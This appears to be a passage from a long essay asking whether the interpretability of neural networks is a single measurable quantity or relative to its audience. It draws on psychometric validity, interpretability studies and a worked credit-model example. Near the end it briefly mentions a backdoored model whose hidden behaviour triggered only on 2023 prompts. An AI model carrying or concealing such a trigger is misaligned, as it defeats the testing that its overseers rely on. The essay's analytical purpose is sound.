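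To show this, psychologists establish construct validity, an idea Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out in 1955. No single test defines a construct such as anxiety, and a test of it is valid to the extent that its results behave as the theory of the construct predicts. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned part of this idea into a procedure. Different methods of measuring the same construct should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree more with one another than with measures of something else (discriminant validity).

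For interpretability, the second requirement may be harder to meet. Two automatic scores could agree across networks because both are higher for smaller networks or because the same language model produced them, and two versions of the fuzzing test could agree because both put the important token in ninth place. To rule this out, researchers would need to measure the same networks with methods that share as little as possible, and check that the scores don't just track accuracy or size.

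If the measures disagree, averaging them may still be reasonable. Luce and Suppes describe how expected-utility theory values a gamble as the average of its prizes' values, weighted by the probability of winning each prize. These weights are uncontroversial because the gamble itself fixes them. A bank could weight interpretability scores in a similar way if it knew that two thirds of the questions about its loan model would come from rejected applicants and the rest from auditors. The average would be useful for its own model, but a bank that expected a larger share of questions from auditors could rank the same networks differently, as the relational view predicts.

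The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt think that some concepts should never have a single scale. Their examples, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, include poverty and the quality of PhD programmes. Such concepts have too many aspects for one number, so people need either a table of indicators or different measures for different goals. Interpretability may be another such concept. Even without a single scale, we could call one network more interpretable than another for all the tasks in a table if it did better in every row, because it would then come out ahead whatever positive weights we chose.

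### Who treats it as a single scale

The best-known picture of the scalar view is a graph that Chris Olah used to explain how he expected interpretability to change as networks improve. In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) describes the graph but cautions that the post is his own reading of Olah's beliefs. The graph plots interpretability against model strength. The curve starts high, with simple models such as linear regression, then falls because somewhat stronger models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused ones. It rises again as concepts become clearer, and Hubinger's example is that InceptionV1 is more interpretable than AlexNet. Around human-level performance, it starts to fall permanently as networks move on to concepts that are still crisp but alien to people.

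The vertical axis probably doesn't mean the same thing along its whole length. Linear regression is at the top because its coefficients are easy to understand, so a person can understand the whole model. InceptionV1 is above AlexNet because its individual concepts are clearer, though nobody can understand the whole of either network. Hubinger reports that Olah thought a faithful translation of a network into readable code might be as long as the Linux kernel, so a larger network could have clearer concepts and still take far longer to read. In the matrix, one row would record how well people understand a typical unit, and another would record how much of the network they can understand in a week. The two rows might rank a small and a large network differently.

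Hubinger himself thought the final fall at the right-hand end of the graph was an artifact of having a human overseer. With an amplified overseer, roughly a person with AI assistance, he found it plausible that interpretability would keep rising or level off. The same network would then have two interpretability values, depending on the overseer. Someone could still defend the scalar view by fixing the overseer, but the graph would then need a label saying which overseer it assumes.

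*Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, a later post named after the dip in the curve, describes the graph as a vague intuition, so it would be unfair to treat the graph as a considered theory of measurement. The post also notes that the graph seemed to be about image networks and asks whether it holds for language models.

Experimental papers also make this assumption, and there it matters more. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* compares nine image networks using more than 120,000 human responses to 767 units. It concludes that none is easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and that the latest networks appear even less interpretable than older ones. It then recommends designing networks for interpretability, treating it as a property that can be optimised. These results are evidence against the rising part of Olah's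 curve only if networks with clearer concepts also tend to do better on this test.

The experiment gives a lot of information about one row of the matrix, but it can't test whether one row is enough. A matrix with a single row has rank one whatever its entries are, so any study that gives each network one score from one task will appear to fit the scalar view.

### The precedent of temperature

Defenders of the scalar view can point out that physics once had the same trouble with temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, compares thermometers filled with three different liquids. All three read 0 and 100 at the same two fixed points, but their readings differ in between.

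| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first two steps are equal on the mercury thermometer, but on the water thermometer the second is more than four times the first. We couldn't check either thermometer against the true temperature, because finding the true temperature requires a thermometer we already trust. The physicist Ernst Mach concluded that there was no fact about which liquid expands evenly until people chose a standard. Others could have said that each liquid defines its own quantity. The physicist Percy Bridgman took that view of length. He held that measuring with rulers and measuring with pulses of light give, strictly speaking, two concepts, which could share a name as long as their results agreed within experimental error.

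Chang's answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, is that the concept and the instruments improved together. People began with a rough sense of hot and cold and built crude instruments whose readings mostly matched it. The instruments made the concept more precise, which allowed better theories and then better instruments. Agreement between methods was also important. The potter Josiah Wedgwood had used the shrinking of clay pieces to measure temperatures too high for ordinary thermometers. In Chang's view, the methods that replaced his were each as poorly established, and NYU's notes quote Chang's judgement that their main strength was that they agreed with one another. Hardness had a similar history on a smaller scale. The scratch test only ranks materials, but later methods allow ratio scales, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement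 in Science*.

This is a good reply to anyone who rejects the scalar view just because today's measures are crude or disagree about how far apart networks are. It is a weaker reply if the measures disagree about order. The thermometers in the table all rank the five temperatures the same way, so people had a shared ordering to refine. Interpretability tests that ranked networks in conflicting orders would lack this, which thermometers had even before anyone had a theory of heat.

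Water, one of the three liquids, does get the order wrong in places, because it contracts as it warms from 0 to about 4 °C. People kept the idea of temperature and stopped trusting water near freezing, since they could tell from other liquids and by touch that the water was getting warmer. Interpretability could likewise be a single quantity even if one test ranks networks differently from the rest, provided there is a reason to distrust that test apart from the disagreement itself. The marked ninth token in Chen's fuzzing items is such a reason. But if the odd test is a task people need to do, such as catching a network's errors, dropping it would save the scale by leaving out part of what people want interpretability for.

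## Do different measures of interpretability agree?

If interpretability is a single quantity, very different tests should rank networks in much the same order. The best evidence that they do comes from Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), who compared six image networks on two tasks in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. Networks whose features people could locate in a photograph also tended to have features that people could describe.

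### Two tasks and six networks

All six are vision transformers, which divide a picture into small square patches and combine information across them. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B are supervised networks, which learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets for reuse in many applications. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. All four are about the size of ViT-B.

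The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of each network, which gave 3,840 features for ViT-S and 7,680 for each of the others. To compare features that do similar jobs in different networks, they used the same 559 photographs for every network and picked the three features that mattered most for classifying each photograph. People then saw three hints about a feature: an artificial image that activates it strongly, nine photographs that do the same, and heatmaps of where it is active in those photographs.

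In the first task, people clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. (Colin and colleagues avoided an older multiple-choice test because people could beat chance on it with almost no information about the feature.) Let $p$ be the share of the new photograph's heatmap with lower values than the clicked spot, and $p_\mu$ the share with values below the heatmap's mean. The score is

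$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so a click on a spot of average activity scores 0.5 and a click on the most active spot scores 1. Colin and colleagues call this localizability.

In the second task, people described the feature in a short sentence. The researchers used a separate network trained on images and text to score each description's plausibility, which is how well it matches patches cut from the nine photographs. They used a language network to score agreement, which is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. People also rated their confidence, but these ratings matched the other scores poorly.

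The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed the quality checks. The table gives each network's median scores, with localizability as a percentage.

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |

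ViT-B scored higher than every foundation model on all three measures. Across the six networks, localizability correlated with plausibility at 0.84 and with agreement at 0.82, and plausibility correlated with agreement at 0.80. Because one task involves pointing and the other writing, and the two are scored differently, Colin and colleagues think these correlations are unlikely to be a coincidence. They infer that both tasks measure "a stable property of the representations", and suggest that future studies may need only one of them.

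### How far the agreement goes

Six networks is a small sample for this inference. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.84 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.98. The correlation between plausibility and agreement is just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.059), and none of the three correlations would remain significant after correcting for testing all three at once.

Much of the agreement between the measures also comes from the gap between the two supervised networks and the four foundation models. The supervised networks take the top two places on every measure. If the measures were unrelated, the same pair would lead on all three only once in 225 times, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But when we recalculate the correlations from the published medians for the foundation models alone, localizability correlates with plausibility at 0.75 and with agreement at 0.61, while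 plausibility and agreement correlate at −0.04. Four networks are too few to show that two measures are unrelated, but these results give little reason to think that the measures would agree on finer distinctions.

Some of the agreement may come from shared method. The researchers used the same heatmap technique, RISE, for the hints, for scoring the clicks and for choosing which patches to compare with the descriptions. People saw the same kinds of hints about the same sets of features in both tasks, so if the heatmaps were misleading for one network, people would probably click in the wrong place and also write worse descriptions.

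They checked several of these choices. When they rescored the clicks with heatmaps from another technique, the new ranking of the networks correlated with the old one at 0.714 (p = 0.111). ViT-B stayed first, but ViT-S fell from second to fourth, behind DINOv3 and CLIP. This check covers only the scoring, because people had still seen the original heatmaps as hints. The plausibility scores were more robust. Comparing descriptions with whole photographs instead of patches only swapped the top two networks. With six other scoring networks, ViT-B still came first among the networks of its size and SigLIP last.

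The researchers also trained a second autoencoder for each network from a different random start. When they counted only the features found in both autoencoders, localizability changed by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised networks stayed ahead. The result therefore doesn't depend much on the random start, although autoencoders could still suit some networks better than others.

Another limit is that the two tasks Colin and colleagues used are similar. Both test whether people can understand one feature in a network's last layer from pictures. Neither required people to predict the network's output, catch its errors or follow a circuit. If interpretability is a single quantity, results from very different tasks should agree too.

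### Locality and task performance

Colin and colleagues also looked for properties of the networks that predict the scores. The best predictor was locality, which is high when a feature is active in a small part of the picture and low when it is active over most of it. Locality correlated with localizability (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). Networks that grouped objects into broad categories as people do also scored better on one of two datasets, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.85. On the other dataset, the correlations were weaker and not statistically significant.

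Each measure correlates with locality at least as strongly as with the other two measures, which casts doubt on their discriminant validity. Perhaps the three scores mostly reflect how compact the heatmaps are. Colin and colleagues prefer the explanation that a compact activation gives people something definite to look at, such as a wheel, while a diffuse one leaves them to guess what the active regions have in common.

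The scoring formula gives some support to their explanation. Someone who clicks at random will average $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, where $p_\mu$ is the fraction of the heatmap below its mean. That average is 0.5 if half the heatmap is below the mean, but 0.30 if the feature is active only in a small region and 90% of the heatmap is below the mean. Random clicks therefore score lower on local features, so this bias can't explain why networks with local features came out ahead. It seems more likely that locality helps people who learn about features from heatmaps. This doesn't show whether locality would help someone who reads written explanations or has to predict the network's output.

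The evidence on task performance is weaker than the paper's title suggests. None of the three measures correlated significantly with performance on any of three visual tasks, and Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability and capability are largely independent.

| Correlation with performance at | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
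| Outlining objects | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Telling which regions belong to one object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

With six networks, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. The correlation of −0.77 between plausibility and outlining objects (p = 0.072) is almost as strong as the 0.80 between plausibility and agreement (p = 0.059), so it would be inconsistent to treat the 0.80 as evidence for a single quantity but the −0.77 as evidence of no relationship. The data don't establish a trade-off between interpretability and performance, but they are consistent with a fairly large one.

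### Measures that disagree

Elsewhere, researchers have often found that measures disagree. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared seven automatic metrics with 167 people's ratings of 85 explanations. Each explanation described changes to an input that would have changed a model's answer about whether a mushroom is edible, how obese someone is or whether someone has heart disease. The models were collections of decision trees, not neural networks. People rated each explanation on five qualities, such as plausibility and sufficiency of detail, which the researchers averaged into one score.

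Of the seven metrics, only the trust score correlated significantly with the quality score over all 85 explanations. It compares the altered case's distance from real cases of its new class with its distance from cases of other classes. Its correlation was 0.307, which accounts for about 9% of the variation, and the other six were all weaker than 0.1. Some correlations were much stronger within single datasets, but their signs differed between datasets. The diversity metric, which is higher when the changed inputs are less related to one another, correlated negatively with the ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity, so no positive weight could make it a substitute for people's ratings on both datasets.

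Combining metrics didn't help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics with five kinds of statistical model, and even the best kind of model predicted ratings worse, on average, than guessing the mean rating. But they had only 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, so they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more and could have missed a moderately useful metric.

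The five human ratings, by contrast, agreed so well that a single dimension accounted for 74.1% of their variance. But the same person gave all five ratings of an explanation in one sitting, and someone who likes an explanation may rate everything about it highly, so this agreement doesn't necessarily show that people perceive explanation quality as one thing. The study of fake reviews in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* had the same problem. Participants answered questions about the same quality consistently, but statistical tests could not properly separate the six qualities. The researchers kept the six scores apart because earlier work treats the qualities as distinct, and they describe the differences between them as provisional.

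Automatic metrics for the accuracy of explanations have a more mixed record. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods that mark which words or parts of a page most influenced a model's answer about a document. It applied 17 metrics across four models and eight datasets. Many of the metrics test faithfulness, typically by removing or altering parts of the page and checking whether the model's answer changes as the explanation implies. Five of these ranked the methods very similarly, and a sixth correlated with other faithfulness metrics at about 0.5 to 0.65.

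Two other faithfulness metrics, infidelity and monotonicity, did not correlate with the rest. Saifullah and colleagues found that this was because monotonicity, which can only be 0 or 1, was nearly always 0, while infidelity was almost the same for nearly every method. Neither metric could rank the methods in this setting, which is a reason to distrust them even apart from their disagreement with the others.

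*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) introduces a score that resembles forward simulation but doesn't require people. Many explanations give the amount by which each input raises or lowers a model's prediction. Selbæk and Hammer added up these effects for new cases and measured how closely the totals matched the model's predictions. They compared this score with five established metrics on 13 real datasets and four types of model, using four explanation methods.

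| Established metric | Correlation with the new score, all results pooled | Average correlation within one model and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.628 | 0.452 |
| Infidelity | 0.120 | 0.433 |
| Max-sensitivity | −0.237 | 0.035 |
| Complexity | −0.090 | 0.003 |
| Sparseness | 0.190 | 0.012 |

The first two metrics test faithfulness. Max-sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and the last two measure how strongly an explanation concentrates on a few inputs. Within one model and dataset, the new score agrees moderately with the faithfulness metrics and hardly at all with the others.

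We can't tell from a disagreement like this which metric is at fault, so Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations on purpose and checked whether each metric scored the intact version higher. Faithfulness correlation did so 98% of the time, the new score 97% and max-sensitivity 96%. Sparseness did so only 35% of the time and complexity 32%, so both usually gave the damaged explanation the better score. Random noise tends to make a few inputs look more important, so the explanation looks more concentrated.

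Sparseness and complexity may still be good measures of concision, since a concise explanation can be wrong. Conversely, Selbæk and Hammer point out that an explanation that spreads its information over forty inputs would do well on the new score but be useless in practice. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) sort the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and make the general point that an explanation's faithfulness need not correlate with how plausible people find it. An overall score that mixed faithfulness and plausibility would be an index in the sense of the previous section.

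Agreement among metrics can mislead too. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares candidate circuits using three metrics and checks the choices against the circuits' behaviour on new data. In one set of comparisons, all three metrics ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 cases.

### Comparing methods and comparing networks

Most of this contrary evidence concerns which explanation, explanation method or circuit is better, whereas the scalar view is about which network is more interpretable. Two metrics that score two explanation methods on two networks could disagree about which method is better and still agree about which network is more interpretable.

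| | Network A, method 1 | Network A, method 2 | Network B, method 1 | Network B, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First metric | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Second metric | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Two metrics might both score method 1 above method 2 on networks A and B, so a study comparing methods would find perfect agreement. But the first metric might score A higher than B for both methods, while the second scores B higher. Metrics can also rank networks the same way but methods differently.

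Infidelity has an average correlation of 0.433 with Selbæk and Hammer's score when they compare methods within one model and dataset, but only 0.120 when they pool results from all the models and datasets. The pooled results differ in dataset and method as well as model, so they don't isolate differences between networks. The two correlations still show that a metric can be informative about methods but a poor guide when results from different models are mixed.

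*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trains 30 autoencoders in each of three settings and tests whether those with more interpretable features are also better for steering the language model's output. Because it holds the language model fixed, its results compare ways of dividing a network rather than different networks.

The disagreements among methods and metrics therefore don't refute the scalar view, but they do weaken the case for scoring networks with whichever metric is convenient, because the choice of metric might decide the result. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) notes that most publications leave out how their metrics relate to others. Studies that compare networks often can't show this because they use only one measure. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* is one such study, and it acknowledges that the field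 has no clear gold standard. The study by Colin and colleagues is valuable because it applies more than one measure to the same networks.

### What a decisive study would need

Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix, a procedure for assessing construct validity, could separate real agreement between measures from the effects of a shared method. Researchers measure every concept with every method and compare all the correlations, as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) explains. That paper adapts the procedure to 56 AI benchmarks, checking whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models similarly. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) applies the matrix to measures of explanations.

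To measure interpretability, researchers could give people two very different tasks, such as describing features and catching a network's errors. Participants would do each task with two kinds of explanation, such as heatmaps and written sentences. Each network would get four scores, and the correlations between these scores across networks would help distinguish three hypotheses.

| Pair of scores | Interpretability is one quantity | Interpretability depends on the task | Agreement comes from shared explanations |
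|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, different explanations | High | High | Low |
| Different tasks, same explanations | High | Low | High |
| Different tasks, different explanations | High | Low | Low |

Colin and colleagues have data only for the middle row, where a high correlation fits both the first hypothesis and the third. The bottom row would be the most informative. Real results would probably fall between these patterns. For such cases, *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) describes fitting a common factor to all the scores and checking whether the residuals are still correlated, which would suggest a further dimension.

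Even high correlations in all three rows would not be enough if every score followed accuracy or size. Some of the networks would need to match in accuracy and size but differ in how they were trained, so that researchers could check whether the scores still agree. Each task also needs a control group that sees no explanation, because someone who always clicks on the main object in a photograph may do well without knowing anything about the feature.

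With thirty networks, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.8 would narrow to between roughly 0.6 and 0.9. Comparisons on this scale are feasible when they don't require new experiments with people. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024) correlates measures of how closely image networks resemble human vision across 42 networks. One of its behavioural measures had a higher correlation with measures based on an early visual area of the brain than with other behavioural measures, so researchers can't assume that measures with similar names will agree.

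Experiments with people would cost more, but perhaps not prohibitively. Colin and colleagues analysed about 2,200 responses per network, so testing thirty networks with two kinds of explanation would take about 134,000 responses. At their rate of pay, and with the same share of participants failing the checks, payments would come to about $13,000. Catching a network's errors would take longer than clicking on a photograph, so the actual payments would be higher. The researchers would also have to prepare explanations for every network.

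## Interpretable to whom, and for what purpose?

Even a study with several tasks and several kinds of explanation would measure only how well one group of people understood the networks. On the relational view, another group might rank the same networks differently, because people have different questions and differ in which answers they can use.

### Explanations as answers to questions

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen worked out a version of this idea for science in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and points out that the same words can ask several such questions. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can ask why it was Adam who ate it, why he picked an apple, or why he ate it instead of throwing it away. Van Fraassen represents a why-question as

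$$Q = \langle P, X, R \rangle$$

where $P$ is the fact that needs explaining. The contrast class $X$ contains $P$ and the alternatives that did not happen, and the relevance relation $R$ determines what kind of fact counts as a reason. An answer has the form "$P$, and not the rest of $X$, because $A$", where $A$ is true and relevant in the sense of $R$. The situation in which someone asks the question fixes $X$ and $R$. After a fatal car crash, a doctor may cite loss of blood and a road engineer the shape of the bend. Both are right, but neither answer would be much use to the other person.

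Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen puts no limit on the relevance relation $R$, so the position of the planets at someone's birth could count as an explanation of their death. Páez also complains in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) that accounts of this kind lack objectivity. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) nevertheless argues that AI needs a theory with a place for the audience. People demand explanations of AI systems largely because users expect to understand them, so a correct answer that no user can grasp does not meet the demand. The paper accepts that such a theory must not become purely subjective. One way to prevent this is to let the audience choose the question but not decide whether the answer is right. Whether an explanation is true of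 a network, and whether people make better predictions after hearing it, are matters of fact.

### What changes with the reader

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) distinguish six roles. Creators build a system, operators enter its inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make decisions based on those outputs. Decision-subjects are the people affected by the decisions, data-subjects are those whose personal data went into training, and examiners audit the system. Tomsett and colleagues argue that a person's role shapes their goals, and define interpretability as how far someone can gain and use the information a system provides. The same improvement can therefore help one person and not another. Data-subjects never see the outputs, so explanations of single outputs don't help them, but information about the training data might. Most executors might benefit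 from explanations of single outputs but not from information about the training data.

In *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks* (2020), Zhou and Danks argue that interpretability is not intrinsic to a model, according to a summary in *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (Corrêa de Araújo, de Almeida Maia and Pedrini, 2025). Engineers, users and affected people have different goals, so researchers should measure interpretability against those goals, although there are no agreed criteria for doing so.

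Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, asks what each person needs to know. He borrows a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, by which a system is opaque to someone who does not know all the elements relevant to explaining it. Which elements are relevant depends on the question, and Zednik takes four kinds of question from David Marr's work on vision: what the system does (which outputs it gives for which inputs), why those outputs are appropriate given what the inputs represent in the world, how the system gets from input to output, and where in the hardware this happens. Zednik says operators mostly ask what, creators ask how and where, and nearly everyone else asks why.

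An experiment by Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues, which Zednik describes, shows how much these questions can differ. They studied networks that read sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) from left to right. A network that works out the inner brackets first should represent −1 after reading the 3. A network that drops the brackets and adjusts the signs should represent 6 at that point (5 − 2 + 3). Both strategies give −1 as the final answer, so someone who could predict every final answer still wouldn't know which one a network used. Classifiers trained on the networks' activations fitted the second strategy better.

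Páez gives three reasons for making a reader's understanding the goal. The first is that explanations in the traditional sense must be true, and he thinks nobody can trace a deep network's decisions to particular causal paths in its hidden layers. That now looks too pessimistic, since Olah's group has traced such a path for the car unit in InceptionV1, but his other two reasons don't depend on this claim. The second is that there is no single best explanation for all readers to work towards. A physics student is supposed to become an expert and master the best explanations in the field, but a parole officer who uses a prediction model is not supposed to become a computer scientist. The third is that trust involves a decision to act, and two people with the same explanation can reasonably decide differently if they have different amounts to lose.

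Páez thinks an explanation needs more than the reader's approval. He compares a simplified account of a network to a subway map, which distorts distances but has to show the right stations and connections. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such representations "true enough", and whether one is true enough depends on its purpose.

### One credit model, three readers

To see how this works in practice, consider an invented network that a bank uses to score loan applications. It has two units in its middle layer. Let $D$ be the applicant's debt and $I$ their income, both in thousands of pounds, and let $Y$ be their years at their current address. $Z$ is 1 if they live in a particular district and 0 otherwise. Then

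$$a_1 = \max(0,\; D - 0.4\,I), \qquad a_2 = \max(0,\; 10Z - Y), \qquad \text{score} = a_1 + a_2$$

and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 10. One applicant earns £30,000, owes £20,000 and moved to the district two years ago. Both units have an activation of 8, so she scores 16 and the bank refuses her.

The loan applicant wants to know what she could change. If she owed £6,000 less, $a_1$ would fall to 2, her score would be 10 and she would get the loan. That explanation is true and she can act on it, whereas the two activations would mean nothing to her.

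Suppose many people born abroad have recently moved to this district, and a regulator wants to know whether the bank discriminates against them. The applicant's explanation doesn't help because it covers only debt. The regulator needs to compare her with someone who has the same income, debt and years at one address but lives in another district. That person scores 8 and gets the loan. The regulator also needs to know how many people are in her position, which depends on who applies as well as on the network. If everyone in the district had lived at the same address for ten years, $a_2$ would always be 0 and the district would never affect a decision.

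An engineer who has to remove the effect needs to know where the network computes it. The unit $a_2$ computes it, and deleting $a_2$ leaves the part that compares debt with income intact. The regulator's comparison shows that something is wrong but not which weights to change.

The readers also need different degrees of accuracy. "Each £1,000 of debt adds one point" is accurate enough for the applicant, who has to lose six points. But the rule fails once her debt falls below £12,000, because $a_1$ is already 0. If she had no debt, the rule would predict a score of −4, but the network would give 8. An engineer who relied on the rule would misunderstand the network.

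Their interests can conflict as well. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a lender may not want applicants to understand the system too well, in case they game it. Zednik suggests that European data protection law may entitle applicants to know which factors counted but not how the bank calculated the result, and he notes that lawyers dispute whether the law gives applicants any right to an explanation. An examiner investigating an old decision needs the system to still be able to give the explanation it would have given at the time. Preserving that ability may be costly if the bank keeps updating the network, and it makes no difference to an engineer improving the current version.

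Which of two networks is more interpretable can depend on who needs the explanation and why. Suppose a second bank's network computes the same scores as the first with forty units, each of which mixes debt, income and district. The applicant can get the same explanation as before, since hers depends only on inputs and outputs, but the engineer will struggle to understand the network. Suppose a third bank's network has units that each do one clear job, but a refused applicant would have to change eight things at once to get a loan. The third network is easier for the engineer to understand than the second, but harder for the applicant to use.

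A person's job is only a rough guide to what they need. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises role-based frameworks for treating roles as fairly static and confusing expertise with need. An auditor who knows little about machine learning might still want to see individual features, as the regulator would if the bank denied that district mattered. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) studied practitioners in industry and found that interpretability depended on their role in the organisation, but also on what they negotiated with colleagues at different stages of a project. It is therefore safer to specify an audience by its question, background knowledge and available time than by job title.

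### Does dependence on an audience rule out measurement?

If interpretability varies with the audience, it does not follow that it has no value until someone specifies an audience. Even if it had no value until then, it would not follow that nobody can measure it. People often confuse these three claims.

As with the tasks in the matrix, audiences can differ in their scores without contradicting the scalar view, as long as they rank the networks in the same order. We need to name an audience only if the rankings differ, as the engineer's and the applicant's do for the last two banks.

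Leblanc (2023) argues in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* that interpretability "cannot be objectively computed" and is an opinion, because it depends on how a judge makes sense of a model and on the judge's preferences. But many properties depend on something outside the object and are still measurable. Solubility, for example, depends on the solvent. The table shows roughly how many grams of a substance dissolve in 100 grams of liquid at room temperature.

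| | Water | Pure alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Table salt | 36 | Less than 0.1 |
| Iodine | 0.03 | More than 20 |

Whether salt or iodine is more soluble depends on the liquid, but a chemist can measure the solubility of each in any given liquid precisely. Interpretability could likewise have a definite value for each audience but no value independent of audience. This is closer to what most defenders of the relational view believe. Tomsett and colleagues say their definitions suggest that interpretability should be quantifiable, and they cite a framework by Amit Dhurandhar and colleagues that scores interpretability by how well a particular person or machine performs a particular task.

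Leblanc's point about preferences is a stronger objection to asking people for their opinion of how interpretable a model seems than to asking them questions with right or wrong answers, such as asking refused applicants how much debt they would have to repay. Leblanc accepts that many metrics could measure how interpretable a model is to a given person, so even on his account the problem seems to be that no single value holds regardless of who is judging.

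The comparison with solubility has limits. One sample of pure water dissolves as much salt as another, but two engineers may differ greatly in how well they understand the same network, and studying one network may make the next one easier. Researchers would have to recruit many people from a defined population and vary the order in which participants see the networks, or show each person only one. The margins of error would be far wider than a chemist's, but that is true of most measurements of people.

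Solubility depends on the substance as well as the solvent. For many plastics and organic liquids, chemists can estimate whether one will dissolve in another from three numbers for each, known as Hansen solubility parameters. Networks might similarly have several intrinsic properties that, together with facts about the audience, predict how well people understand them. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, list four influences on how well an explanation works: the observer, the observer's goal, the complexity of the model and the structure of the explanation. The relational view requires only that the observer and the goal affect the ranking.

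### Alternatives to the relational view

The philosopher Maya Krishnan rejects the search for a definition of interpretability. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) reports her argument that this search reduces every problem with opaque networks to a lack of transparency, although other solutions exist. Her view is attractive in the case of the credit model, because the regulator can find the district's effect by changing that one input and comparing the scores, without examining any units or deciding what "interpretable" means. Grote takes a related but milder position on medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He holds that opacity is a problem insofar as it may undermine efforts to ensure that a model works beyond the cases it learned from, or to help clinicians and machines make good decisions together. Researchers could measure success at either purpose directly,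 without also giving the model an interpretability score.

Erasmus and colleagues find the point that there are other solutions compelling, but reply that it is no reason to give up defining interpretability. Those solutions also may not be enough. In the credit model, the regulator knew to vary the district, but in a network with hundreds of inputs, the discrimination might come from a combination that nobody thinks to try, just as a tester who used only 2023 prompts would have missed the hidden behaviour in Hubinger's model. People then have a reason to look inside and to ask which networks allow them to find such things. Krishnan's argument is more persuasive against treating a high interpretability score as a goal in itself.

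Erasmus and colleagues disagree with van Fraassen about what an explanation is. They argue that whether someone can explain a network's output does not depend on the audience or on the network's complexity. In one traditional account, proposed by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim in 1948, we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts. For a network that classifies breast tissue in mammograms, the weights and architecture serve as the laws, the pixel values are the facts, and the classification follows by calculation.

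If a result follows from a law $L$ and some facts $E$, it still follows when we replace $L$ with a hundred narrower laws that together imply $L$. The deduction is harder to read, but it remains a deduction whoever reads it. Erasmus and colleagues argue similarly about explanations that cite statistical laws, causal processes or mechanisms. They conclude that adding complexity does not make a network less explainable, and they accept that many unsatisfying explanations therefore still count as explanations.

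They agree that understanding, by contrast, depends partly on the person, so an explanation that an engineer understands may baffle a radiologist. They define interpretation as people turning an explanation into a more understandable one. One way to do this is to restrict the explanation to fewer cases. For example, $a_2$ is 0 for anyone who has lived at the same address for at least ten years, so their credit score is debt minus 40% of income, or 0 if that is negative. This explanation is accurate and much easier to understand, but it leaves out what the regulator is looking for.

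This account treats explainability as a property of the network alone, but it doesn't give the scalar view a way to rank networks. If a complete calculation is enough for an explanation, every network whose weights we have is equally explainable. Any ranking would have to come from how well people understand the explanations, and Erasmus and colleagues agree that understanding depends on the audience. Their dispute with van Fraassen is therefore mostly about which answers count as explanations.

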